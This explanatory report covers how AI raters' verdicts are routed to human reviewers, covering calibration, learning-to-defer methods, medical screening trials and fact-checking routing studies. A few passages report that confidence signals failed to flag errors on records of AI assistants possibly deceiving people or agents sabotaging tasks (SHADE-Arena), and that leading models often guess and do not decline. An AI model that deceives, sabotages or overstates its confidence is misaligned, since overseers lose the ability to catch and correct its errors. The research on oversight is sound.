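Rater A is perfectly calibrated, because it reports 80% confidence on every item and is right on 80% of them. But its score can't help decide which items to hand to a human, because it is the same for every item. Suppose a human rater is right on 72% of both the easy and the hard items. If Rater A hands over a random 50 of the 100 items, accuracy falls on average from 80% to 76%. If Rater B hands over the 50 items with the lower score, it gets 48 of its remaining 50 right and the human gets 36 of the other 50 right, so accuracy rises to 84%.

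The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. For Rater B, the right answer has higher confidence in 54% of such pairs and the two are tied in 42%, so the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. A score of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

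Rater C is badly overconfident, but it has the same AUROC as Rater B because it ranks the items in the same order. With a threshold between 90% and 99%, it would hand over the same 50 items and reach the same 84%. Calibration matters when the threshold isn't chosen to fit the rater's scores. In the image experiment, the AI compared its score with the average accuracy of people. Under that rule, if people averaged 72%, Rater B would hand over the hard items and Rater C would hand over nothing.

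*Isotonic regression* can correct miscalibrated confidence scores if some items have gold labels. It replaces each score with the accuracy observed at that score, while ensuring that a higher score never receives a lower value. Suppose answers at 70%, 80%, 90% and 99% confidence are right 55%, 68%, 64% and 90% of the time, respectively. Accuracy drops between the second and third levels, so the method replaces both values with the combined accuracy of the two levels, which is 66% if they contain equally many answers. The corrected scores are then 55%, 66%, 66% and 90%.

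Applied to Rater C, isotonic regression would turn 99% into 96% and 90% into 64%, making Rater C's scores identical to Rater B's. It could not help Rater A, because it never reverses the order of two scores and cannot create a distinction the original scores lacked. The correction can also stop working when the model or the type of item changes, and checking for this requires new gold labels.

An AUROC computed over a whole set of items can also hide a weakness on the items that matter most. The people in the image experiment could tell easy images from hard ones, so their certainty would have had a respectable AUROC overall, even though it was little better than noise among the hard images.

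### How often leading models guess

A model that recognises the limits of its knowledge should sometimes decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models guess instead. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that half of the responses that were not fully correct were wrong answers, not that half of all responses were wrong.

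Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from 17 November, reports 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. It also reported figures for two Google models, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

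The models that know the most still guess more than some that know less. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% right answers. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong, and its guessing rate must be about 57%. Gemini 4 Argon got only 48% right, but it got only about 2% wrong. When it gave a full answer, it was right about 96% of the time, compared with 87% for Fable 5.2.

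Whether Argon or Fable 5.2 is more useful depends on how much human time is available. If people took over every question that the model did not fully answer, Argon would leave them about half of the test and Fable 5.2 about 9%. Argon's answers would need less checking, but an organisation with few human raters could not handle the questions it left. A low rate also does not by itself show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and a model could reach 0% by refusing every question.

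Guessing rates change quickly between releases. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It then rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate also varies with effort settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. A rule that sends items to people whenever the model declines to answer could therefore send far more or far fewer after a model update.

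These rates describe how models behave, which may not reflect the information they have about their own uncertainty. A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing over declining to answer, since a guess may be right. A model that learned to guess for this reason might still give inconsistent answers when asked the same question ten times, which would show uncertainty that can't be seen in a single answer. The rates also come from factual questions, so a model that rarely guesses on those could still be overconfident when it judges an argument or a plan.

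### What users think models know

People who decide when to trust a model's answer need to judge the model's knowledge as well as their own. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people judge a model's knowledge. Participants saw a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence and with whether each answer was right.

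The study found that people overestimated how often the model was right, which is a failure of calibration. They were also worse than the model's internal confidence at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, which is a failure of discrimination. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Part of the problem was that the model's ordinary explanations did not convey its doubts. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. The models in the study are now several generations old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. But the result, like the image experiments, supports using the model's own confidence to assign items, provided that someone has checked that confidence against gold labels. Showing the confidence to a human rater, however, can lead to over-reliance when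 the model is confidently wrong.

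## The rule for handing a case to a human: learning to defer

A routing rule needs both the AI rater's confidence and the human's chance of judging the same item correctly, because a human may be even less likely than an unsure AI to get it right. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that estimate both from past cases and hand an item to a human only when this should improve the result.

### Chow's reject option

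These methods grew out of work on machines that may decline to answer. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces that work to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. In Chow's setting, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and a fixed amount c, between 0 and 1, for declining. If the machine's best answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. The machine should therefore answer when 1 − p is at most c. If c is 0.3, it should answer when its best answer is at least 70% likely to be right.

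A person has to judge the items that the machine declines, and that person also makes mistakes, more often on some items than on others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) to account for this. They proved that Chow's setting is the special case in which the human does equally well on every item. For example, setting c to 0.3 amounts to assuming that the human has a 70% chance of being right on each item.

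### The deferral loss and the best rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put a price on each possible assignment. For any item, X is what the model can see, Y is the gold label, h(X) is the model's verdict and M is the human's. The system sets r(X) = 0 to keep the item and r(X) = 1 to hand it over. The *deferral loss* is

L = E[ 1{r(X) = 0} · 1{h(X) ≠ Y} + 1{r(X) = 1} · (1{M ≠ Y} + c) ]

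where E stands for the average over all items, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. An item that the model keeps costs 1 if the model is wrong. An item that goes to the human costs 1 if the human is wrong, plus c in either case. Here c covers only the price of asking, because the loss counts the human's errors separately. If a wrong verdict does $20 of damage and a human rating costs $1, c is 0.05.

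The best rule follows from comparing the two options on a single item. Let a(x) be the model's chance of being right on an item that looks like x, and b(x) the human's chance. Keeping the item costs 1 − a(x) on average, and handing it over costs 1 − b(x) + c. Handing over is cheaper when

b(x) − c > a(x)

The human should get an item when the human's chance of being right, b(x), minus c is greater than the model's chance of being right. The total loss is the sum of the losses on each item, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for every item minimizes the expected total. If the human is always right, b(x) is 1 and the rule becomes Chow's.

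The human may have information the model lacks, as the emergency doctors did when they could ask about blood thinners. But the system has to choose whether to defer before it has that information, so b(x) is an average, the share of correct human verdicts among all items for which the system has the same information.

### Why a confidence threshold can fail

Suppose an AI rater and a human rater have the following chances of being right on two items, and human time is free:

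| | Item A | Item B | Expected correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges both | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
| Human judges both | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| Human judges items below 0.7 AI confidence | 0.50 (human) | 0.85 (AI) | 1.35 |
| Best rule | 0.60 (AI) | 0.95 (human) | 1.55 |

A threshold of 0.7 gets both assignments wrong and does worse than either rater alone. No other threshold matches the best rule, because any threshold high enough to hand over item B also hands over item A. If asking the human carries a penalty of 0.05, item B should still go to the human, since 0.95 − 0.05 is more than 0.85. Once the penalty exceeds 0.10, the AI should keep both items.

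A threshold of 0.7 suits the human's average accuracy but not item A, which the human finds even harder than the AI does. Chow's rule recommends 0.7 for a human who is right 70% of the time, and this human averages 72.5%. Madras and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine. A model may be poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment and would normally pass such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its low confidence.

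Thresholds work well when people's accuracy varies little with the AI's confidence. In the image experiment by Fügener and colleagues, a threshold near people's average accuracy achieved most of the possible gain. Thresholds do harm when people and the AI struggle with the same items and people's accuracy drops faster than the AI's.

### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Nobody knows a(x) and b(x) in advance, so a system has to learn from past cases. Making its deferral loss on those cases as low as possible is difficult because of how neural networks learn. The training program repeatedly calculates which slight change to the network's internal numbers would lower the loss, then makes that change. But the deferral loss counts errors, so almost every slight change leaves it exactly the same, and it jumps only when a verdict or an assignment flips. The program therefore usually can't calculate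 which change would help. Finding the best solution by other means is no easier. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that the problem is NP-hard even in simple settings, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large instance of the problem in a reasonable time.

Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the real loss. Ordinary classifiers already learn this way, usually with cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Cross-entropy falls steadily from 2.3 when p is 10% to 0.1 when p is 90%, so even a small increase in p lowers the loss.

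A surrogate is *consistent* if whatever minimises it also minimises the deferral loss. This guarantee assumes that the system can represent any rule and has unlimited data, so a consistent surrogate can still produce a poor system when the model is small or the examples are few.

### Learning from simulated decision-makers

Madras and colleagues lacked suitable records of human decisions, so they simulated the human with a second classifier that had extra information. In one dataset, the task was to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The second classifier also had data on which defendants had reoffended violently. It was wrong in 24% of cases, compared with 29% for the model.

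The researchers then made the decision-maker erratic by flipping 30% of its decisions about defendants younger than average, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The system that had learned to defer handed over more of the cases with older defendants and fewer of those with younger ones. Its best versions were more accurate than both the model and the decision-maker. A comparison system with a fixed penalty for declining did not select cases this way, and the first 10% of cases it handed over helped little more than the last 10%.

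For this test, the researchers had to drop a simpler design that used only the model's score to decide when to defer to a human. That design cannot account for a defendant's age, even if age determines how reliable the human is.

Mozannar and Sontag later proved that the loss in this approach is not consistent when extended to more than two possible answers. In their image experiments, a system trained with a loss of this type learned never to defer. The model's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's stayed constant, so never deferring appeared to be the best policy.

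### Deferral as one more answer

Mozannar and Sontag's solution was to treat deferral as an additional answer. A rater that chooses between "true" and "false" gets a third score, for "ask the human". The softmax function turns the three scores into shares that add up to 1. The loss for an item is then

−log(share of the right answer) − 1{M = Y} · log(share of "ask the human")

For each training item, the right answer earns credit, and "ask the human" also earns credit, but only if the human was right. The researchers proved that this surrogate is consistent, the first such proof for tasks with more than two answers. When the surrogate is minimized, each share equals a true probability divided by 1 + b(x). The divisor is the same for all three shares, so the option most likely to be right gets the largest share.

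For item A above, the shares are 0.60/1.5 = 0.40 for the AI's preferred verdict, 0.40/1.5 = 0.27 for the other verdict and 0.50/1.5 = 0.33 for the human, so the AI answers. For item B, the shares are 0.44, 0.08 and 0.49, so the human answers.

This method trains the model's verdicts and the deferral decision together. The alternative is to train one model to judge the items and another to predict when the human is right, and then compare their confidence. That approach is also consistent, but the judging model cannot adapt to the human. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the human judges the larger group perfectly and the model can draw only one straight boundary. If the model is trained separately on both groups, it fits neither, but joint training lets it leave the larger group to the human and concentrate on the smaller one.

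In 200 simulations of this kind, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training. The gain came from a variant that ignores the model's errors on training items that the human got right. This variant is not guaranteed to be consistent, and the consistent version only matched separate training. On ordinary photographs, with a simulated expert who knew some of the ten categories perfectly and guessed on the rest, joint training led by about one point. With only 2,000 training images, it led by nearly eight points, 70.1% to 62.3%.

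In another test, Mozannar and Sontag used real human answers. About fifty people had labelled each image, and the test simulated a typical person by drawing from these labels. This person was right 95.2% of the time. The separately trained system scored 95.1%, no better than the human alone, and the jointly trained system scored 96.3%. But the jointly trained system sent about 48% of the images to the human, while the separately trained one sent about 21%. The comparison set c to zero, so it did not penalize the additional human work.

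Overall accuracy can also hide who bears the errors. In a test on offensive tweets, the researchers compared how often tweets in African-American English and other tweets were wrongly flagged. The gap between the two rates was 23 percentage points for the model alone and 3 for a simulated human, but it rose to 45 when a separately trained system divided the tweets between them.

### When the human seems to be right more than 100% of the time

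An organisation that pays for human time needs an estimate of b(x) itself, because it has to subtract c from it. Mozannar and Sontag's method does not provide a reliable one, as Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, discovered. If s is the share for "ask the human", the implied human accuracy is

b = s ÷ (1 − s)

A share of 0.33 implies an accuracy of 50%, as for item A. A share of 0.6 implies 150%, which is impossible. The share never exceeds one half at the exact minimum of the surrogate, but real training does not reach it. In a test with 10,000 images, the estimated human accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of them.

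Capping these estimates at 100% does not fix them, because it implies that the human is never wrong on those images. Even after capping, the estimates missed the human's real accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average. Verma and Nalisnick replaced the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each possible verdict and one for whether the human is right, each giving a probability between 0 and 1. The average error fell to 3.0 points, and the method remained consistent. The drawback is that the probabilities of the different verdicts no longer have to add up to 1.

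Cao and colleagues traced this problem to losses that treat "ask the human" exactly like the other answers, rather than to softmax, which many people had blamed. Verdicts exclude one another, so their probabilities must add up to 1. But the human can be right whether the model is right or wrong, so the human's accuracy does not belong in the same sum. They proved that any consistent, symmetrical loss of this kind has the same problem. Their version keeps softmax for the verdicts and estimates the human's accuracy on a separate scale.

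### Deferral for a model that already exists

Organisations that use a large language model as an AI rater usually cannot retrain it for each group of human raters. Two-stage methods leave the model unchanged and train only the router that assigns the items. *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning* (2024) attributes the rise of these methods to large pretrained models, and describes the choice between one stage and two as a trade-off between flexibility and the amount of data needed. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) uses a two-stage method because both of its sources of predictions already exist, and the router only has to learn which one to use for each case.

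The mathematical obstacle remains even when the model is held fixed. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explains that the two-stage loss jumps whenever a case's assignment changes. The router therefore needs a surrogate loss too.

The *decoupled* surrogate in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) suits both situations. It adds two ordinary cross-entropy losses, one for the verdict and one for whether the human is right. This separates the two estimates completely. In Cao and colleagues' version, the estimate of the human's accuracy still depends on the scores for the verdicts, so errors in one can disturb the other.

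The difference matters most when there are many similar experts. In a test with 32 simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped, the decoupled system classified 91.9% of images correctly, and the model alone 90.8%. The system trained with the extended version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss managed only 71.2%, because every expert who is right adds another term to the loss and pulls training away from the verdicts. The differences were small with real human labels. Given 20 human answers per image, the decoupled system scored 96.2% and its rivals between 94.6% and 96.0%.

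The researchers also compared one-stage and two-stage training, using separate networks for the model and the human, and found that average accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Letting the two estimates share part of a network added less than half a point. With a finished AI rater, the method amounts to calibrating the AI's confidence, training a classifier to predict when the human is right, and comparing the two probabilities. This is essentially the separate training that did poorly in Mozannar and Sontag's experiments. Their objection applies to models that are too weak to handle all the items or have too few examples to learn from. It applies less to a capable AI rater that already exists.

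### Giving the human evidence, or asking for it

In all these methods, the human sees only the item and decides alone. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both the expert and what extra information the expert gets, such as passages relevant to a factual claim. Each source of information carries a penalty, and it is worth giving to an expert if it should reduce the expected loss by more than that penalty. The extra information can make an expert who would otherwise be a poor choice the best one.

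Their work also contains a simple example of an inconsistent surrogate. One expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra evidence and 0.90 with it. Another has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the evidence. A natural surrogate multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of evidence. One version ends up scoring each expert by 2√(uv), where u and v are the expert's two costs. That gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the second because of the first expert's high cost with the evidence, an option it would never use.

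Their own method avoids this mistake. On two datasets, including the fact-checking dataset FEVER, it had the lowest average loss at every fee they tried. However, it learns from verdicts the same expert gave both with and without the evidence. A model can judge the same item afresh each time, but a person can't forget evidence they have read, so a study with human raters would need different people for the two conditions.

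*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the human decides deferred cases. In its approach, *learning to ask*, the system can request human input and pass it to a second model, which makes the decision. The paper shows why this can help, using a task whose four possible answers depend on two yes-or-no facts. The model knows one fact, the human knows the other, and each guesses the missing one at random. Each is right half the time, and no deferral rule can do better than 50%, but a model given both facts is always right.

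Under their rule for a limited budget, the system estimates how much a human's input would reduce the expected loss on each item, then asks about the items with the largest reductions. If people can answer questions about 10% of the items, the system asks about the top 10%.

The results on real data are more modest. Pugnana and colleagues used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each examined by at least three physicians for four conditions. When the second model received only a simulated physician's overall verdict, learning to ask did no better than deferral. When the model instead received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, learning to ask beat deferral by up to five percentage points. It beat both the physician alone and the model alone only if it asked about at least 95% of the images, which saves almost no human time. Because those shares summarise several physicians' reports,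 some of the gain may come from consulting more people rather than asking a better question.

### Two medical tests

*CoDoC* (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a two-stage system that learns whether to rely on a diagnostic model's opinion or the clinicians'. It works from the model's confidence scores, according to *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, which applies a similar idea to liver scans. Such a system is more flexible than a confidence threshold. If past cases show that people do better than the model at a confidence of 0.85 and worse at 0.60, it can hand over the cases at 0.85 and keep those at 0.60. But it has to treat two scans with the same score alike, even if one shows a condition that doctors recognise easily.

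*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023) reports a test on data from a British breast-screening programme in which two readers examine each scan and arbitration settles disagreements. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. These results are strong, but the system was not making decisions about patients, and Google DeepMind (2023), which developed it with Google Research, refers to a "hypothetical medical setting". The test also has the same limit as the experiment by Fügener and colleagues, because the clinicians had read all the scans, not just those that CoDoC passed on.

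The Swedish MASAI trial tested a related idea on patients. European guidelines recommend that two people read every screening mammogram, but according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries struggle to keep this up because they lack experienced radiologists. The trial randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the second group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

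The interim analysis covered 80,033 participants. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading work in the AI group. It also reports 12% fewer interval cancers (cancers found between two screenings) with AI. That difference was not statistically significant, but the trial aimed to show that AI support was no worse.

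MASAI is good evidence that a risk score can direct human attention without a loss of safety, but it is weaker evidence for deferral in the strict sense. A radiologist read every scan, so the AI never made the final decision. The score measured the risk of cancer, and nobody estimated whether people or the software would judge a particular scan better. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists also saw the software's findings while reading the scans. The trial therefore tested routing and assistance together and cannot show how much each contributed.

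### What the theory assumes

Every method here learns from past human answers on similar items. Each training example needs the item, a human verdict and a gold label, and gold labels are scarcest for the hard AI outputs on which deferral matters most. Mozannar and Sontag's analysis suggests that learning when to defer takes more data than learning when to decline, because the system must also model the human. They partly remedied this in the experiment with real human labels by training a classifier on 5,000 images to predict when people make mistakes, then using its predictions to fill in the missing human results for 50,000 others.

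Once a system is in use, it receives new human answers only for the items it hands over. If people get better at the items it keeps, the system cannot detect this unless it also sends some of those items to a human, for instance a small random sample.

The basic theory also treats the human as a fixed source of answers, but real raters gain experience, get tired and leave. Deferral may also change how well they judge. Madras and colleagues suggest training on the decisions of many people, since people tend to share some habits of judgement. This makes the system less dependent on any one person, but the estimate then describes a typical rater, who may differ from the one on duty. Researchers have begun to relax the assumption of a fixed human, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

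Finally, the proofs assume that future items come from the same distribution as past ones and that the model stays the same. A software update breaks the second assumption. *Performance across different versions* compared two releases of a mammography program. The older release gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. A rule that sends scans with a score of 10 to two radiologists would therefore treat some scans differently after the update.

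The items can change as well. Training a model on raters' verdicts changes its outputs, so a router that learned from the old outputs has to assign new ones. The router's estimates of who judges better may fail first on the kinds of output that training changed most.

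## Sending AI outputs to a human or a model by confidence

The simplest router uses only the AI rater's confidence. It accepts confident verdicts and sends the other items to people, so nobody has to estimate how well people would do on each item. It fails when people struggle with the same items as the AI, as in the two-item example in the previous section. Three studies have tested confidence-based routing on material that people might have to check when they oversee AI, and only one found a clear benefit.

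### A fact-checking study in which routing helped

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. People and an AI rater both judged whether each sentence was accurate.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

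1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select word-for-word quotes from the results.
4. Explain what the quotes imply about each claim.
5. Rate each claim, and rate the sentence as accurate only if every claim is.

The researchers ran the rater 50 times on each sentence and kept the runs in the correct format, about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of runs that gave this verdict became its confidence. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence ranged from 50% to 100%.

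The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for paid online studies. The researchers had not selected them for skill at fact-checking but let them search the web. Each sentence received 5.5 human ratings on average, and the most common rating became the human answer. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

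The router kept the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the human vote. This sent 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people:

| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 sentences sent to people | Other 1,638 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% | about 92% |
| Human majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | about 82% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 71.3% | about 92% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. On the 280 unsure sentences, the AI was right about 169 times and the human vote about 200 times. Sending these sentences to people therefore added about 30 correct verdicts, which is 1.6% of 1,918 and accounts for the whole rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. This helped because the AI's accuracy was 32 points lower on the unsure sentences than on the confident ones, while people's accuracy was only 11 points lower.

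The gain took roughly 60 hours of human work (280 sentences at 5.5 ratings each and about 25 ratings an hour), or two hours for each additional correct verdict. A single rater per sentence would have taken less time but produced a smaller gain. In a later round, individual raters without assistance were right on about 67% of these sentences, which would have brought the total to about 88.7%.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result. They picked 62% because it was one of the thresholds with the highest accuracy, which partly fits the threshold to chance patterns in the data. The significance test (p = 0.012) doesn't account for this choice. Two other results make it less likely that the gain was due to chance. Routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 74%, and when more practised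 raters later judged the same sentences, the 62% threshold gave 90.3% accuracy. But neither result shows how the threshold would perform on new sentences, which Jain and colleagues acknowledge as a key limitation. The paper's appendix also gives 84.7% for the human vote instead of 80.6%, without explanation, though the AI alone is more accurate than the human vote on either figure.

### A broader study in which it hardly helped

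Xu and colleagues tested routing on more varied material. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including logic puzzles, questions about long stories and graduate-level science, and three sets of records in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. They left out one source, SimpleQA, because GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of it. Of the remaining 1,586 items, they used 634 to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and the other 952 only for testing.

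GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The AI's answer was the most common of the 20, and its confidence was the average stated for that answer, corrected with isotonic regression. The human answer was a majority vote of up to three people from a pool of 420 lay raters. The raters also stated their confidence, which the researchers corrected the same way.

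The study compared four routing rules:

| Rule | The human answer counts if |
|---|---|
| One threshold | the AI's confidence is below a threshold |
| Two thresholds | the AI's confidence is below one threshold and the human's is above another |
| Comparison | the AI's confidence is not higher than the human's |
| Threshold and comparison | the AI's confidence is below a threshold and not higher than the human's |

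The pure comparison rule needs a human answer to every item, so it saves no human time. The researchers used it only on the items where the AI was least confident. On the full test set, the AI alone scored 68.9%, the single threshold 69.2%, and the other two rules 69.3%.

The best rules got only four more of the 952 verdicts right than the AI alone did. In Xu and colleagues' results, three of the four came from FACTS Search, a set of factual questions, and one came from the science questions. Accuracy on the other six sources did not change. The human vote was right and the AI wrong on 85 items (8.9%), but the router sent only nine of them to people. Since the net gain was four, the router must also have sent people five items that only the AI got right.

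The AI's average confidence in each group of items explains why the router missed so many:

| Who was right | Items | Average AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 77% |
| Only people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

The AI was least confident on items that neither it nor people got right, so a low threshold mostly sends people questions they can't answer. A high threshold sends them more of the items that only people get right, but also many that only the AI gets right, which are three times as common. Even the best single threshold, chosen using the test answers, would have reached only 69.5%.

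Confidence was least useful on the deception records. On a sample of 191 items from all eight sources, the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.81, so it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. On the three deception sets, every score the researchers tried had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance, and recalibration cannot fix that. These sets made up less than a fifth of the test but contained 28 of the 85 items that only people got right. On SHADE-Arena, the records of agents that may be sabotaging a task, a perfect router would have raised accuracy from 57.8% to 79.7%, but the best rules did not raise it at all.

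The study had very low statistical power, with only a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points. Before collecting data, the researchers calculated from Jain and colleagues' results that they would need 1,500 items to detect a gain from routing, but only 952 remained for the test. The small sample matters less for the finding that the router missed 76 of the 85 items on which people could have helped.

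The results also depend on the choice of raters and model. Lay people scored 44.3% on the science questions, and scientists in the relevant fields would presumably have corrected more of the AI's errors. The AI rater was a single small model, and another model's confidence might have been more informative. The human raters could also consult other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so their mistakes may have been more like a model's.

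### Why the two studies differ

The clearest difference between the two studies is how well people did when the AI was unsure. In the fact-checking study, people scored 71.3% on such items and the AI scored 60.5%. Xu and colleagues looked at the 122 test items with the lowest AI confidence in each source, and found that the human vote was right on 35.2% of them and the AI on 37.7%. The AI's low confidence was justified in both studies, but only in the fact-checking study did it identify items that people could judge better than the AI.

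Part of the reason is probably the form of the questions. When a sentence can only be accurate or inaccurate, a rater who guesses is right half the time. Many questions in the broader study had several options or asked for an answer in the rater's own words, so both sides could easily be wrong. Lay raters can also look up a fact, but searching the web helps much less with a hard chemistry problem.

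The overall gap in ability was also larger in the broader study, where the AI led the human vote by 19 points, compared with 7 in the fact-checking study. A wider gap makes it harder to find a group of items on which people do better than the AI.

Two other explanations seem weaker. The first is that Jain and colleagues measured confidence by agreement between runs, whereas Xu and colleagues used the confidence the model stated. But Xu and colleagues also tested measures based on agreement, which did no better on the deception sets. The second is that the fact-checking study chose its threshold with hindsight. This probably made its result look better, but the same advantage would have added only about 0.2 points in the broader study.

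### Stronger models and more evenly matched raters

Shi and colleagues tested routing in October 2026 with Claude Sonnet, Gemini and panels of lay raters. Routing failed on average, even though the panels were nearly as accurate as the models and the complementarity region was larger than in the study by Xu and colleagues. This suggests that the gap in ability is not the main obstacle.

The researchers measured confidence in several ways, including the model's stated confidence and agreement among five answers, with and without recalibration. Combining these measures with different datasets, models and groups of raters produced 260 configurations. For each configuration, they reported whichever routing rule did best on the test items, which overstates how well routing performs. Even so, routing scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human and the AI.

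Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, and Gemini's had 0.68. Neither is much worse than the 0.75 of Rater B in the earlier example, where routing raised accuracy by four points. But the human in that example was equally accurate on easy and hard items, so the AI's confidence alone was enough to decide where to send each item.

Calibrating confidence on different kinds of datasets together caused another problem. The researchers' calibrated confidence matched accuracy better across the whole collection, but within individual datasets the two still differed by 14 to 18 percentage points on average. A confidence of 80% might then mean 95% accuracy on one dataset and 65% on another, so a single threshold would send people too many items from the first and too few from the second. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single kind of task.

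Shi and colleagues also tried signals other than stated confidence. With Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model whose internals researchers can inspect, they trained classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer was right. The classifiers helped on some datasets but not consistently. Another router assigned items by content, using the patterns of human strength that Xu and colleagues described. It found more of the items on which people could correct the AI than a router based on agreement between answers did, but it also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones. On the deception tasks, both routers missed many of the same items that people could have corrected.

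All three studies used online raters without specialist training, so they cannot show whether confidence would be a better guide if the low-confidence items went to experts. Experts might do well on the questions that both the AI and lay people got wrong.

### A threshold with a guarantee

An organisation can set a limit on how often an AI rater's verdicts may differ from people's and let the AI judge only as many items as that limit allows, rather than look for the threshold with the highest accuracy. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method for doing this. Its AI raters compare two answers to the same request and predict which one most people would prefer.

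The method needs a confidence score that reflects how likely people are to agree with the AI. Models tend to overestimate this likelihood, so Jung and colleagues had the AI imitate several people. They showed it five comparisons with the choices one real person had made, and asked it to predict the probability that this person would prefer each answer in a new pair. They repeated this with examples from four other people and averaged the probabilities. If the probabilities for answer A are 90%, 80%, 95%, 40% and 70%, the AI chooses A with a confidence of 75%.

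On AlpacaEval, a collection of chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from 22 to 10 percentage points. Most of the improvement did not depend on real preferences, since the gap still fell to 11 points when the researchers replaced people's choices in the examples with random ones. Real choices made more difference for summaries of online posts, where the gap was 8 points with random choices and 4 with real ones.

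The next task is to find a safe threshold:

1. Collect human verdicts on a sample of items, about 500 in most of the tests.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 99.9%, and count how often the AI disagrees with people on the sample items that reach it.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, allowing for the luck of the sample.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop when the upper limit exceeds the chosen risk. Use the last threshold that passed.

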